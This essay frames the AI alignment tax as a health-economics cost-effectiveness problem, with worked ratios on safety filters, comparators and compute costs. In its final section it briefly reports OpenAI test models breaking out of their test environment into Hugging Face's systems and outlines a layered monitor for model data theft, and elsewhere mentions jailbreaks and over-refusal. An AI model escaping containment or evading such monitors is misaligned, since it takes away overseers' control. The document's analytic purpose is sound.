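# Measuring the alignment tax as an incremental cost-effectiveness problem

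## What the alignment tax is and how health economists compare costs with effects

The alignment tax is everything that a developer gives up to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer, compared with a stated alternative. It may include computation, electricity, months of delay or some of the model's ability to do useful work. Researchers have published many estimates of the tax, but few use the same unit. Even when we know the size of the tax, we can't tell from that alone whether the added safety was worth it. Health economists face the same problem when a new drug works better than the old one but costs more. Their standard procedure centres on the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the extra cost of an option divided by its extra effect.

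Suppose a company runs a model that operates a computer for its users, clicking, typing and opening files, and wants to keep it from doing damage. The company can add a simple guard or an elaborate one. *SafePred* (2026) compared both kinds. The simpler guards gave moderate safety with little delay and few tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that operators use to measure cost. The elaborate guard that the paper proposes, also named SafePred, scored highest on every safety measure but used more tokens. The paper calls the added computation "a reasonable trade-off" for the gain. That may be true, but to check it, a reader would need to know how many extra tokens it takes to prevent each error and how many the company would be willing to use to prevent one.

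### Where the idea comes from

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, crediting the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano wanted a word for the tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is as competent as possible, and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had earlier expressed a related claim in terms of time. Alignment Forum's *Aligning adds time* proposes that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every corner, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing power.

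EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's distinction between two responses to the tax. One is to pay it, by persuading companies to bear the cost or helping them coordinate so that they bear it together. The other is to reduce it, through research that brings safe methods closer to unsafe ones in price and capability. Comparing costs with effects is useful for both, because it can help people paying the tax see what they get for it and people trying to reduce it see which safe method is closest to being worth its price.

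Most definitions of the alignment tax specify in advance what an aligned system is compared with. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) defines the tax as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also starts from an unaligned alternative, and warns that the word "tax" can mislead because the cost includes developers' time, computation and lost performance as well as money. An unaligned system is a sensible baseline for measuring the total tax, but a poor one for most actual decisions. For example, a company that already trains its model to refuse dangerous requests may be deciding whether to add a filter, in which case the relevant cost is the filter's. Health economists measure extra cost and extra effect against an alternative they call the comparator, and they insist on stating what it is.

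Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made the tax measurable in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by testing language models with and without a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves well. On Python coding problems, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the two largest better, so a tax can be negative.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) then divided the tax by what the developer loses. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, such as researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one fit to release. Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave rough figures for InstructGPT, the company's early model trained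 with human feedback to follow instructions. Its development tax was perhaps 5–20% of what it had cost to develop GPT-3, the model it was built on. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of writing the team could do the same work in three months because it could reuse data and code. InstructGPT scored lower on some standard tests, yet people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike added that this preference does not account for the downside of refusing legitimate requests.

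Leike also proposed a way to express lost performance as extra computation. If the safer model performs worse, the developer can let it try each task several times and keep the best answer, with enough tries to match the old model. The extra computation is the tax, so a model that always needs two tries carries a 100% tax. Leike then counts a model that needs four tries on 10% of its tasks as having a 40% tax. By the rule of the first example, the tax should be 30%, since the model would have made one of the four tries anyway. The error is small, but an incremental method is meant to prevent errors of this kind. The same arithmetic explains why a measure that greatly raises the cost of a few actions can add much less to the total. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives the example of a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of a system's actions, which comes to a tax of roughly 10%.

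The alignment tax affects which safety techniques developers adopt. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise expects developers to adopt techniques that are simple to implement and reduce general capability only slightly. But a low tax is a weak reason to choose an intervention, since doing nothing has the lowest tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

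### Some terms for AI systems

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of text. Its developer then adjusts its behaviour in a stage called post-training. Safety training is the part of post-training that is meant to reduce harmful output. Its methods include preference optimisation, which trains the model to give answers that human or automated raters prefer, and training on examples of good answers. *Safety intervention* is a broader term for any training step, filter, monitor or rule that a developer adds to make a system safer.

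A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words long, before it answers. This makes it better at mathematics and programming but more expensive to run. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should have prevented, such as a dangerous request presented as a scene in a novel. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In safety work, it usually sorts text into harmful and harmless, and the developer sets it to block what it marks as harmful.

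Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer process. *Who Pays More for Safety* (2026) measures cost only on harmless requests. It defines "safety cost" as the usefulness that answers to these requests lose through safety training. The paper compares languages, and its design shows why the comparator matters. A model may answer badly in a language because safety training made it overcautious, or because it was never proficient in that language. Only a comparison with the same model before safety training can separate the two causes.

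### Health technology assessment and the QALY

Health technology assessment formally compares medical treatments by cost and effect to decide what a health system should pay for. It developed in the 1970s, when new drugs and equipment, such as the CT scanner, were arriving faster than budgets could absorb them. Showing that a treatment worked was no longer enough to justify buying it, because a health system with a fixed budget that buys one treatment has to go without another. Someone therefore has to judge whether the patients who benefit from a purchase gain more than others lose. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence does this.

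Treatments are hard to compare because they do different things. One drug prevents strokes, another relieves pain, and a hip operation lets people walk. Economists put these effects on one scale with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by health. A year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0, so two years at a weight of 0.5 equal one year in full health. The weights come largely from surveys in which people compare states of health, and they are contested. In 2010 the US Congress barred a new federally backed research institute from using cost per QALY as a threshold, out of concern that such measures undervalue the lives of people with disabilities.

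An assessment of this kind is a cost-effectiveness analysis, which leaves the effect in its own unit. A cost-benefit analysis instead converts the effect into money and subtracts the cost, so it can show directly whether something is worth doing. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, the analyst need not put a price on a life, but the result is a cost per unit of effect, and someone still has to decide whether that cost is acceptable.

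In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) applied cost-benefit analysis to language models, though not to safety. They assigned a dollar value to each mistake, each delay and each question a model declines to answer, and added these up. On hard mathematics problems, reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent. This approach suits a business that can estimate what an error costs. It is much harder to use when the error is a set of working instructions for a weapon. That is the main reason to borrow from health economics, where analysts have long worked without putting a dollar value on the outcome.

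### The ratio and the cost-effectiveness plane

Write C₁ and E₁ for the cost and effect of the option under study, and C₀ and E₀ for those of the comparator. Then

ICER = (C₁ − C₀) / (E₁ − E₀).

In an invented example, the usual drug for an illness costs £2,000 per patient and gives 5.0 QALYs, while a new drug costs £8,000 and gives 5.3. Dividing the extra £6,000 by the extra 0.3 QALYs gives an ICER of £20,000 per QALY gained. Dividing the new drug's whole cost by its whole effect would give about £1,500 per QALY, but the drug looks that cheap only because this calculation counts the five QALYs patients would have had on the usual drug.

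Economists plot such results on the cost-effectiveness plane. The comparator is at the origin, with extra effect on the horizontal axis and extra cost on the vertical axis. The axes divide the plane into four quadrants. The figures below are again invented.

| Position against the comparator | Extra cost | Extra effect (QALYs) | ICER | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More effective, costs more | +£6,000 | +0.3 | £20,000 | Depends on what a QALY is worth to the payer |
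| More effective, costs less | −£1,000 | +0.1 | −£10,000 | Adopt the new option |
| Less effective, costs more | +£1,000 | −0.1 | −£10,000 | Keep the comparator |
| Less effective, costs less | −£6,000 | −0.3 | £20,000 | Depends on whether the saving makes up for the loss |

A ratio of −£10,000 can describe a treatment that saves money and adds QALYs or one that costs more and loses QALYs, so analysts do not report negative ratios on their own. Among positive ratios, a lower figure is better in the top row, where it is the cost of each QALY gained, but a higher figure is better in the bottom row, where it is the money saved for each QALY lost.

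The two middle rows show simple dominance. One option dominates another when it is no worse on either cost or effect and better on at least one. The analyst can rule out the dominated option without deciding what a unit of effect is worth. (A stricter test, extended dominance, also removes options that a mixture of two others would beat. The remaining options form the efficiency frontier.) An intervention with a negative alignment tax, such as the prompt that Askell and colleagues gave their largest models for coding, dominates the unaligned alternative if it also makes the model safer.

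*EcoAlign* (2025) compares two versions of a safety method for steering models that handle images as well as text. The full version takes account of computing cost as it searches for a safe and useful answer. Removing the cost term raised average cost from 21.2 to 79.6 units, while the score on one safety test went from 96.5 to 96.4. At least on that test, the full version is the better choice regardless of how much one values safety.

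After ruling out dominated options, a buyer often still has to choose between a more effective option and a cheaper one. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well language models enforce a written policy supplied with the material they check. GPT-5.5 scored best overall, but it cost much more than several models with comparable scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 scored above 52% for far less, and Gemini-3.5-Flash scored close to 50% at the lowest cost of the frontier models in the comparison. None of these models dominates GPT-5.5, which scored highest, or Gemini-3.5-Flash, which cost least, so a buyer has to decide how much a few extra points are worth.

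### What carries over to AI and what does not

Much of this applies directly to the alignment tax. The costs of a safety intervention may be measured in computation and its effects in the reduction in successful jailbreaks, and the ICER does not require a common unit. There are usually several competing interventions, and listing a separate "tax" for each against an unaligned model does not help anyone rank them. The evidence is also weak in ways health economists would recognise. Drug trials are often short, and many compare a drug with a placebo when the doctor's real alternative is another drug. Health agencies still make decisions by stating their assumptions and checking how much the result changes when the assumptions change. The results of a paper that tests a safety method on two models and one set of jailbreaks should be analysed in the same way.

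The most serious gap is that AI safety has no common unit of benefit like the QALY. Researchers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed in a test. But a ten-point reduction on one test is not equivalent to a ten-point reduction on another, and neither can be converted into harm prevented in the world. An ICER in computation per point can therefore rank two filters tested against the same attacks, but not, for example, a filter against a monitor that watches for sabotage by the model itself.

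There is no agreed threshold for how much to give up in exchange for one more unit of safety. Other safety-critical fields use numerical targets, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats a one-in-a-billion failure rate only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the records of past failures, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful.

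The last of those conditions fails partly because people attack AI systems on purpose. A blood-pressure drug works as well the year after its trial as it did during it, but a filter may become less effective because attackers can study it and look for a way around it. If they find one, the effect in the denominator shrinks while the cost stays the same. Antibiotics are a partial parallel, since they lose their effect as bacteria evolve resistance, but bacteria don't adapt deliberately.

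### Work that comes close

Several papers have built similar ratios. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) measures how far a model's other values shift for each unit of improvement in the value that training targeted. This divides a side effect by a gain, much as an ICER divides a cost by a gain.

*Do LLMs Have Values* (2026) turns the fraction over. It compares three ways of changing the values a model expresses (a prompt, added reasoning steps and further training) by dividing the size of the change by the computation spent:

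η = ‖v_after − v_before‖₂ / Cost.

Here v is a list of scores for the model's values, and the numerator is the distance between the lists before and after the intervention. The cost of added reasoning is about twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens generated, and the cost of training is about six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Health economists would object that distance has no direction, so a change for the worse counts as much as an equal change for the better. They would also object that the paper treats the cost of a prompt as negligible, which lets the ratio become arbitrarily large, and that it compares each intervention with the unmodified model instead of the next-best alternative. The paper does not use the ratio to decide which intervention to recommend.

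*EcoAlign* multiplies safety by usefulness and divides by cost, and this index has a related weakness. An option with half the safety, the same usefulness and a quarter of the cost would score twice as high, even if the loss of safety were unacceptable.

Two other works analyze the cost of safety without experimentally comparing particular interventions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that adopts whichever safety measures reduce risk most per unit of cost, for instance because it will concede to safety-minded stakeholders up to some limit. A health agency with a fixed budget reasons in a similar way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, and finds that even on a very low estimate of the danger, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every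 year. That figure can inform the size of a safety budget, but not the choice between two filters.

Searches in late 2026 found no published study that applies the whole procedure, from choosing a comparator to testing uncertainty, to a set of competing safety interventions. The ratios below are therefore new calculations from published data and do not appear in the cited works.

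## Choosing the decision-maker, the alternatives and the period

Before counting any costs, an analyst has to settle whose decision the analysis is for, what else that person could do and how far ahead to look. According to *Problem Structuring in Economic Evaluation*, this is the first stage of an evaluation. The decision-maker sets some requirements, such as the perspective and the discount rate, and the analyst works out the rest within them. In AI safety no agency sets the requirements, so the analyst makes all the choices and could make them to favour a particular technique. Writing the choices down before seeing any results makes this harder.

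*Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) provides a checklist of 28 items that a published health economic evaluation should report, including the comparators, perspective, time horizon and discount rate, each with the reason for choosing it. The checklist does not specify which comparator to choose, so a study can satisfy it and still make a poor comparison. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage using it to score studies.

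England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) goes further and prescribes most of the answers in a set of methods called the reference case. This keeps evaluations of different treatments, such as a cancer drug and a hip implant, consistent. Analysts may add results that use other methods, but must justify them and keep them separate.

The form below adapts both models to a safety intervention. The example entries describe an invented company deciding whether to release a new chat model with a filter against fraud.

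| Line | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who decides, and about what | The company, on releasing the new model with the filter |
| Users | Who will use the system, and for what | The general public, for everyday questions |
| Perspective | Whose costs and benefits count | Society's, with the company's and users' shares shown separately |
| Intervention | The technique or bundle, and its settings | One filter, on its strict setting |
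| Alternatives | Everything the decision-maker could really do instead | Keep the old model; use the lenient setting; release later |
| Period | Start, end and reason | One year, the model's expected life |
| Timing of costs | One-off and recurring costs | £120,000 to build, £80,000 a year to run |
| Discount rate | The rate, and whether another would change the result | None, because the period is one year |
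| Capability | The model that supplied the data, and the models the result should cover | The new model only |

### Whose costs and benefits count

Suppose in its first year the filter costs the company £200,000 and blocks one million harmless requests. It also prevents 400 frauds in which the model would otherwise have helped the fraudster. Of the 400 victims, 20 would have been users of the service, and four would have brought a claim against the company.

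| Perspective | Given up | Gained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | £200,000 | 4 claims avoided | £50,000 per claim |
| Users | 1 million harmless requests refused | 20 users spared a fraud | 50,000 refusals per fraud |
| Society | £200,000 and 1 million refusals | 400 frauds prevented | £500 and 2,500 refusals per fraud |

A company that looked only at its own row might reasonably decide against the filter, even if most people would accept £500 and 2,500 refusals to stop a fraud. Adding up the rows can also overstate the loss to society. If the company raises its prices to recover the £200,000, users pay the money instead, and the total for society should still include it only once. If annoyed customers leave for a rival, the company loses their whole subscription, but society loses only what they liked better about the first service.

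NICE mixes two perspectives. It counts health effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers, but in the reference case it counts only costs to the health service and publicly funded social care. It leaves out lost productivity and reports costs to other parts of government separately. It does this because it does not set the health budget and is trying to get the most from it. A developer with a fixed safety budget could similarly compare its own costs with the harm avoided for everyone. It would then report £500 per fraud avoided, and the million refusals would be left out unless the analyst listed them as a side effect. A societal perspective that shows who gains and who loses is a safer default.

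Some of the burdens on users don't appear on a computing bill. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to models of that class, including business customers' traffic, to investigate attacks. For a law firm or a hospital, this requirement may matter more than an occasional refusal.

### What the alternative really is

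The table above compares the model with and without the filter. That comparison is useful to the company only if it would consider releasing the model unfiltered and has no better option.

NICE tells analysts to be inclusive when they first list comparators. A treatment belongs on the list if it is established practice in the health service, even if regulators never approved it for that use. Leaving out a real alternative can make an intervention look much better than it is. Suppose the lenient setting of the fraud filter costs the same, prevents 380 of the 400 frauds and refuses only 100,000 harmless requests. The strict setting then prevents 20 more frauds but refuses 900,000 more harmless requests. That is 45,000 refusals per extra fraud prevented, compared with 2,500 per fraud if the lenient setting is left out. For a reasoning model, the list might also include the same model before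 its reasoning training.

Including an alternative that nobody would choose is just as misleading. Suppose the company's lawyers would never let it release the new model unfiltered. Without the filter, the company would keep selling its old model, which costs as much to run as the new model and filter together.

| Option, over one year | Useful answers | Frauds assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Old model with its present filter | 70 million | 20 |
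| New model with the new filter | 89 million | 30 |
| New model without a filter | 90 million | 430 |

Compared with the unfiltered new model, the filtered one gives a million fewer useful answers and prevents 400 frauds. Compared with the old model, it gives 19 million more useful answers, so the alignment tax is negative, but ten more frauds succeed, so the safety effect changes sign too. The company then has to decide whether 1.9 million useful answers are worth one additional fraud, rather than whether to filter. If the old model had assisted 35 frauds instead of 20, the filtered new model would have dominated it.

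Anthropic's releases in 2026 show that this is a practical problem. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations, mainly defenders against cyberattacks, and said a general release would have to wait for strong enough safeguards. A public version followed less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic sold the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, which was available to everyone, had classifiers that passed requests about subjects such as cyberattacks to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which was only for vetted organisations, had some of those safeguards lifted.

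The right comparator therefore depends on the user. A vetted security team could have the less restricted model, so the safeguards on Fable 5 are a loss for that team. If a member of the public, who could not have that model, would otherwise have used Opus 4.8, a flagged request gets the answer it would have got anyway. Anthropic's early data showed no flagged requests in more than 95% of sessions. On capability, the tax for that person is therefore negative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise says that a later version is available to all users because of its safeguards.

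A third option was to release Fable 5 later with narrower classifiers. Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards, which sometimes caught harmless requests, to release the model sooner. Comparing Fable 5 only with Opus 4.8 would leave out this option.

Analysts should be wary of "no release" as a comparator because developers can use it to make any safeguard look free, by saying that they would never have released the model without it. Anthropic's claim is more credible than most because the company had held a model back. A model may also need several safeguards before it can go on sale. If the analyst credits each of them with the whole value of the release, the same 19 million answers count several times. The analyst should instead credit that value to the whole set, and judge each safeguard by what would happen if the company dropped it and kept the others.

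Withholding a model from release does not remove all the risk. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An analyst who uses "no release" as the comparator should therefore state whether the company would still use the model internally.

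From society's perspective, the alternative also depends on what other companies have released. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. Moonshot reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on its own test of exploiting real software flaws, where a lower score means less danger (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

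| Comparator | Its score | Change with the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Same model trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points safer |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points safer |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | 33.3% | 47.7 points more dangerous |

The first row measures what the data removal achieved. The last row shows what changed for someone who had been using K3. The middle row matters for society, because attackers could already use DeepSeek's model. If that model is as easy to obtain and use, withholding K3.1 Pro would have kept little from them, at least on this test.

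### One technique or several, and for how long

Developers usually combine safeguards, and the combined effect is rarely the sum of the separate effects. If each of two filters stops 80 of 100 attacks on its own and the pair stops 85, the second filter added stops only five more. The analyst should list each filter alone and the pair as separate options. NICE treats diagnostic tests the same way, comparing whole sequences of tests and, where necessary, evaluating the same test separately at different cut-off points.

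Scope also includes the actions an intervention covers. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* points out that a company can reorganise its work so that the dangerous steps pass through a small amount of computation, much as firms let only a few employees use the bank account. Running an expensive monitor on only those steps is therefore a separate option from running it on everything.

Under NICE's rule, the period should be long enough to reflect all important differences in costs or outcomes. In medicine that often means a patient's lifetime, but a filter built for one version of a model may be used for a much shorter time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that, on 9 November.

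The period matters most when a large part of the cost comes at the start. The fraud filter costs £120,000 to build and £80,000 a year to run, and prevents 400 frauds a year. Over one year, that is £500 per fraud prevented. If the filter lasts three years, the figure falls to £300. If the company replaces the model after three months and has to build a new filter, it rises to £1,400. The actual figure will often be between £300 and £1,400, since a team can reuse data and code, as OpenAI's did after InstructGPT. When several models share a filter, the analyst should say how much of the building cost is assigned to each.

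When a treatment's effects may outlast the trial, NICE recommends comparing several assumptions about the future, including one in which the benefit stops when treatment does. A filter needs a more pessimistic assumption, in which the benefit stops while the company is still paying for it. If fraudsters find a way round the filter after three months but the company runs it all year, each prevented fraud costs £2,000. Fable 5 had problems less than three months after launch. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that both models had returned after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. A new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases.

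A model that anyone can download needs a longer period of analysis, because its developer cannot recall the copies. Moonshot's choice of training data will affect what people can do with K3.1 Pro for as long as they use it, even if the company replaces the model within months.

Discounting gives less weight to later costs and effects. An amount x that arrives in t years has a present value of x / (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual discount rate. NICE uses 3.5% for both costs and health effects, and considers 1.5% in special cases, such as a treatment that saves people from dying and restores them to near-full health for a very long time. The choice of rate hardly matters over the twelve weeks between two versions of Fable, when discounting at 3.5% changes a cost by less than 1%. But a harm fifty years away counts for 18% of its full size at 3.5% and nearly half at 1.5%, so an analyst who wants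 to count distant catastrophes should show the result at both rates.

### Why the tax changes with capability

A result for one model may not hold for the next. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Safety tax functions* describes the tax as a function of a technology's capability. For each level of capability C, some level of safety S would avert the danger. If we measure both by the money or researcher time invested in them, the tax at that point is S divided by C.

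Cotton-Barratt gives two paradigm cases. A *once-and-done* problem has a clean solution that stays cheap to apply. Engineers can correct errors in a noisy signal with error-correcting codes, and builders can use fire-resistant materials in buildings much larger than those they first had in mind. S rises and then levels off. If it levels off at 10 units, the tax is 10% when C is 100 and 1% when C is 1,000. An *ongoing* problem grows with the technology. In computer security, attackers find new openings with each advance in the underlying systems, so S keeps rising. The tax stays the same if S rises in proportion to C, and increases if S rises faster.

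Most real problems mix the two. Error-correcting codes always reduce efficiency slightly, while many individual security holes can be fixed permanently. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a typical dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level once people have done most of the safety research, and places the likely peak for AI in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, adds that AI that automates research could change how much safety work later systems need. If so, today's estimates are a poor guide to the tax in the period when it will matter most.

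These curves are illustrations that Cotton-Barratt does not fit to data. They show the investment *needed* for safety, whereas a published estimate of the alignment tax usually shows what a developer gave up, whether or not it was enough. But Cotton-Barratt also draws a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept, and this version fits cost-effectiveness analysis well. At a fixed capability, moving to a safer curve takes extra investment and removes some risk, which are the two quantities in an ICER.

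Moonshot's figures give a rough idea of the effect of rising capability. Without the cuts to its training data, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3 on the exploit test. The cuts reduced that difference by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Moonshot would have needed a much stronger intervention, and probably a more expensive one, to keep the new model's score as low as K3's.

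## Counting compute, energy and delay

Health economists cost a treatment by identifying every resource it uses, measuring the quantity of each, and multiplying each quantity by a unit value. For a hip operation, the resources might include the implant, time in the operating theatre, nurses' hours and days on the ward. A careful study reports quantities separately from prices, so that a reader in another country can keep the theatre minutes and substitute local wages. Separating them also helps with AI, because the rental price of a chip may change within months while the chip-hours that a filter needs stay the same.

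The table lists the resources that a safety intervention typically uses. Those that don't appear on a computing bill are the easiest to miss.

| Resource | Quantity | Value | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Chip-hours | Rental price, or the value of the work displaced | Once per model |
| Testing | Chip-hours and staff hours | Rental price and wages | Once per model, and after each change |
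| Engineering | Staff hours | Wages and overheads | Mostly at the start |
| Filter or monitor | Chip-seconds | As for training | With every query |
| Human review | Minutes per alert | Wages | With every alert |
| Delay | Weeks | What people would have gained from having the model sooner | Usually once |

### Fixed costs and costs per query

Some of these costs are the same however many people use the model, while others rise with each query. If F is the total fixed cost, N the number of queries over the intervention's life and v the extra cost of each query, then

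cost per query = F/N + v.

The invented fraud filter costs £120,000 to build and £80,000 a year to run. Suppose it checks 90 million requests a year and the running cost rises in proportion to the number of requests, so that v is about 0.09p. Spread over one year's requests, the building cost adds 0.13p per request, for a total of 0.22p. A small company that built the same filter for 9 million requests would pay 1.42p for each, more than six times as much. A large developer's cost per request is therefore a poor guide to what a small one would pay.

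The analyst can also use the formula to compare a one-off measure with a continuing one. Suppose extra safety training would prevent the same frauds for £300,000 and add nothing to the cost of a query. The training would cost £180,000 more than the filter at the start but save 0.09p per query, so it would become cheaper after about 200 million queries, or a little over two years of traffic. If the company replaces the model after three months, the filter is much cheaper. The analyst should also check that v is zero for the trained model, because every query will cost more if the training makes the model write longer answers or reason for longer.

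### From operations to money

Papers often report computation as a number of arithmetic operations, which an analyst has to convert, usually first into GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. For example, a monitor with 8 billion parameters might read 2,000 tokens for each query, performing about two operations per parameter for each token. We assume that the chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100, and that it draws 1 kilowatt (kW), including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

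| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per query | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Chip time per query | 3.2 × 10¹³ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ per second | 0.08 seconds |
| GPU-hours per million queries | 0.08 × 1,000,000 ÷ 3,600 | 22.2 |
| Energy per million queries | 22.2 hours × 1 kW | 22.2 kWh |
| Money per million queries | 22.2 hours × $2 | $44 |

The price of $2 an hour is close to a published estimate. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) reported that their longest final training runs took 1.59 H100-hours for a small model and 10.23 for a large one. They estimated the cost at $3 and $20, which is a little under $2 an hour in both cases.

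The sustained speed is the least certain number in the table. A chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time idle while data loads from memory, so it may run far below 40% of its advertised speed. If it runs at 10%, the time, energy and money are all four times as high. When a paper gives measured GPU-hours, they are better than a conversion.

An analyst should not add the last two rows together, because a cloud company's hourly price normally includes electricity. Adding 22.2 kWh at 10 cents each would count about $2 twice. The error is only 5% here, but it is larger where power is expensive or chips are cheap. A developer that owns its chips can instead add up depreciation, electricity and cooling, and leave out the rental price. In either case, the analyst can still report energy use in kWh. An analyst taking society's perspective can also add the damage from carbon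 emissions, unless the electricity price already includes it.

### Testing can use more energy than training

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also logged the energy used to produce their results. They used preference optimisation to make four open models from the Llama and Qwen families harder to jailbreak, and tried many amounts and mixtures of training data.

| Activity | Runs | Hours | Energy | Energy per run |
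|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 270 | 45 | 735 kWh | 2.7 kWh |
| Safety tests | 1,048 | 1,029 | 1,524 kWh | 1.5 kWh |
| Tests of general ability | 58 | 141 | 171 kWh | 2.9 kWh |

A safety test used about half as much energy as a training run, but the researchers ran nearly four tests for every training run. Testing therefore took two-thirds of the energy spent on safety training and testing combined. An estimate that counted only training would have missed most of the alignment tax.

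Training took less than 4% of the hours but 30% of the energy, because the researchers spread each training run over 4 chips for a small model and 64 for a large one. Clock hours are therefore a poor measure of resource use unless the analyst multiplies them by the number of chips. A paper's conversions are also worth redoing. At the stated rate of 0.158 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the total energy converts to 384 kg, while Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report 387 kg. The difference comes from the row for general tests and is too small to matter.

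How much of the 2,430 kWh belongs in F depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether to pay for such a study should count all of it. A company that adopts the finished recipe should count only its own training and testing, because the energy used to find the recipe is already spent. If the company tests as often as the researchers did, it will use about 9 kWh per model on average.

Human labour cost much more than the training runs. To check whether an automated judge of harmful answers was reliable, five of the paper's authors labelled answers to 1,000 requests, with three people judging each answer. If each judgement took a minute and labour cost $40 an hour, the 3,000 judgements would cost $2,000, a hundred times the estimated price of the most expensive final training run. An adopter who trusts the judge can skip this work, but one whose users speak another language or ask about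 other subjects may have to repeat it.

### OpenAI's 20% monitoring cost

Running a safeguard at a leading AI company takes far more compute. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. In August, internal tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the level of cyber-risk that OpenAI's policy classes as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, including new monitoring that requires compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model to produce output, both when customers use it and during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts.

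The monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and search the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour. The most serious alerts go to staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

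The first stage can be cheap because the model has already done most of the work. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a related check, which inserts a few tokens partway through an answer and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at that point. They describe the overhead as negligible, and the check needs less memory than a separate guard model. Later stages cost more per case but see fewer cases. With three stages,

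overhead = c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃,

where c is what a stage costs as a share of the compute it examines, and f is the share of the work that reaches it. OpenAI has not published these numbers, but an invented set shows how they could produce 20%. Suppose the first stage costs 1% and sees everything, the second costs as much as the original work and sees 10% of it, and the third costs nine times as much as the original work and sees 1%. The total is 1% + 10% + 9% = 20%. If a different workload sends twice as much to the later stages, its overhead is 39%. This may be part of the reason that, as OpenAI says, the cost varies substantially between workloads.

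The 20% is a share of the monitored inference, not of everything OpenAI computes. If the company monitors 30% of its inference, total inference rises by 6%. If inference is half of all its computation, total computation rises by 3%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't complete this calculation.

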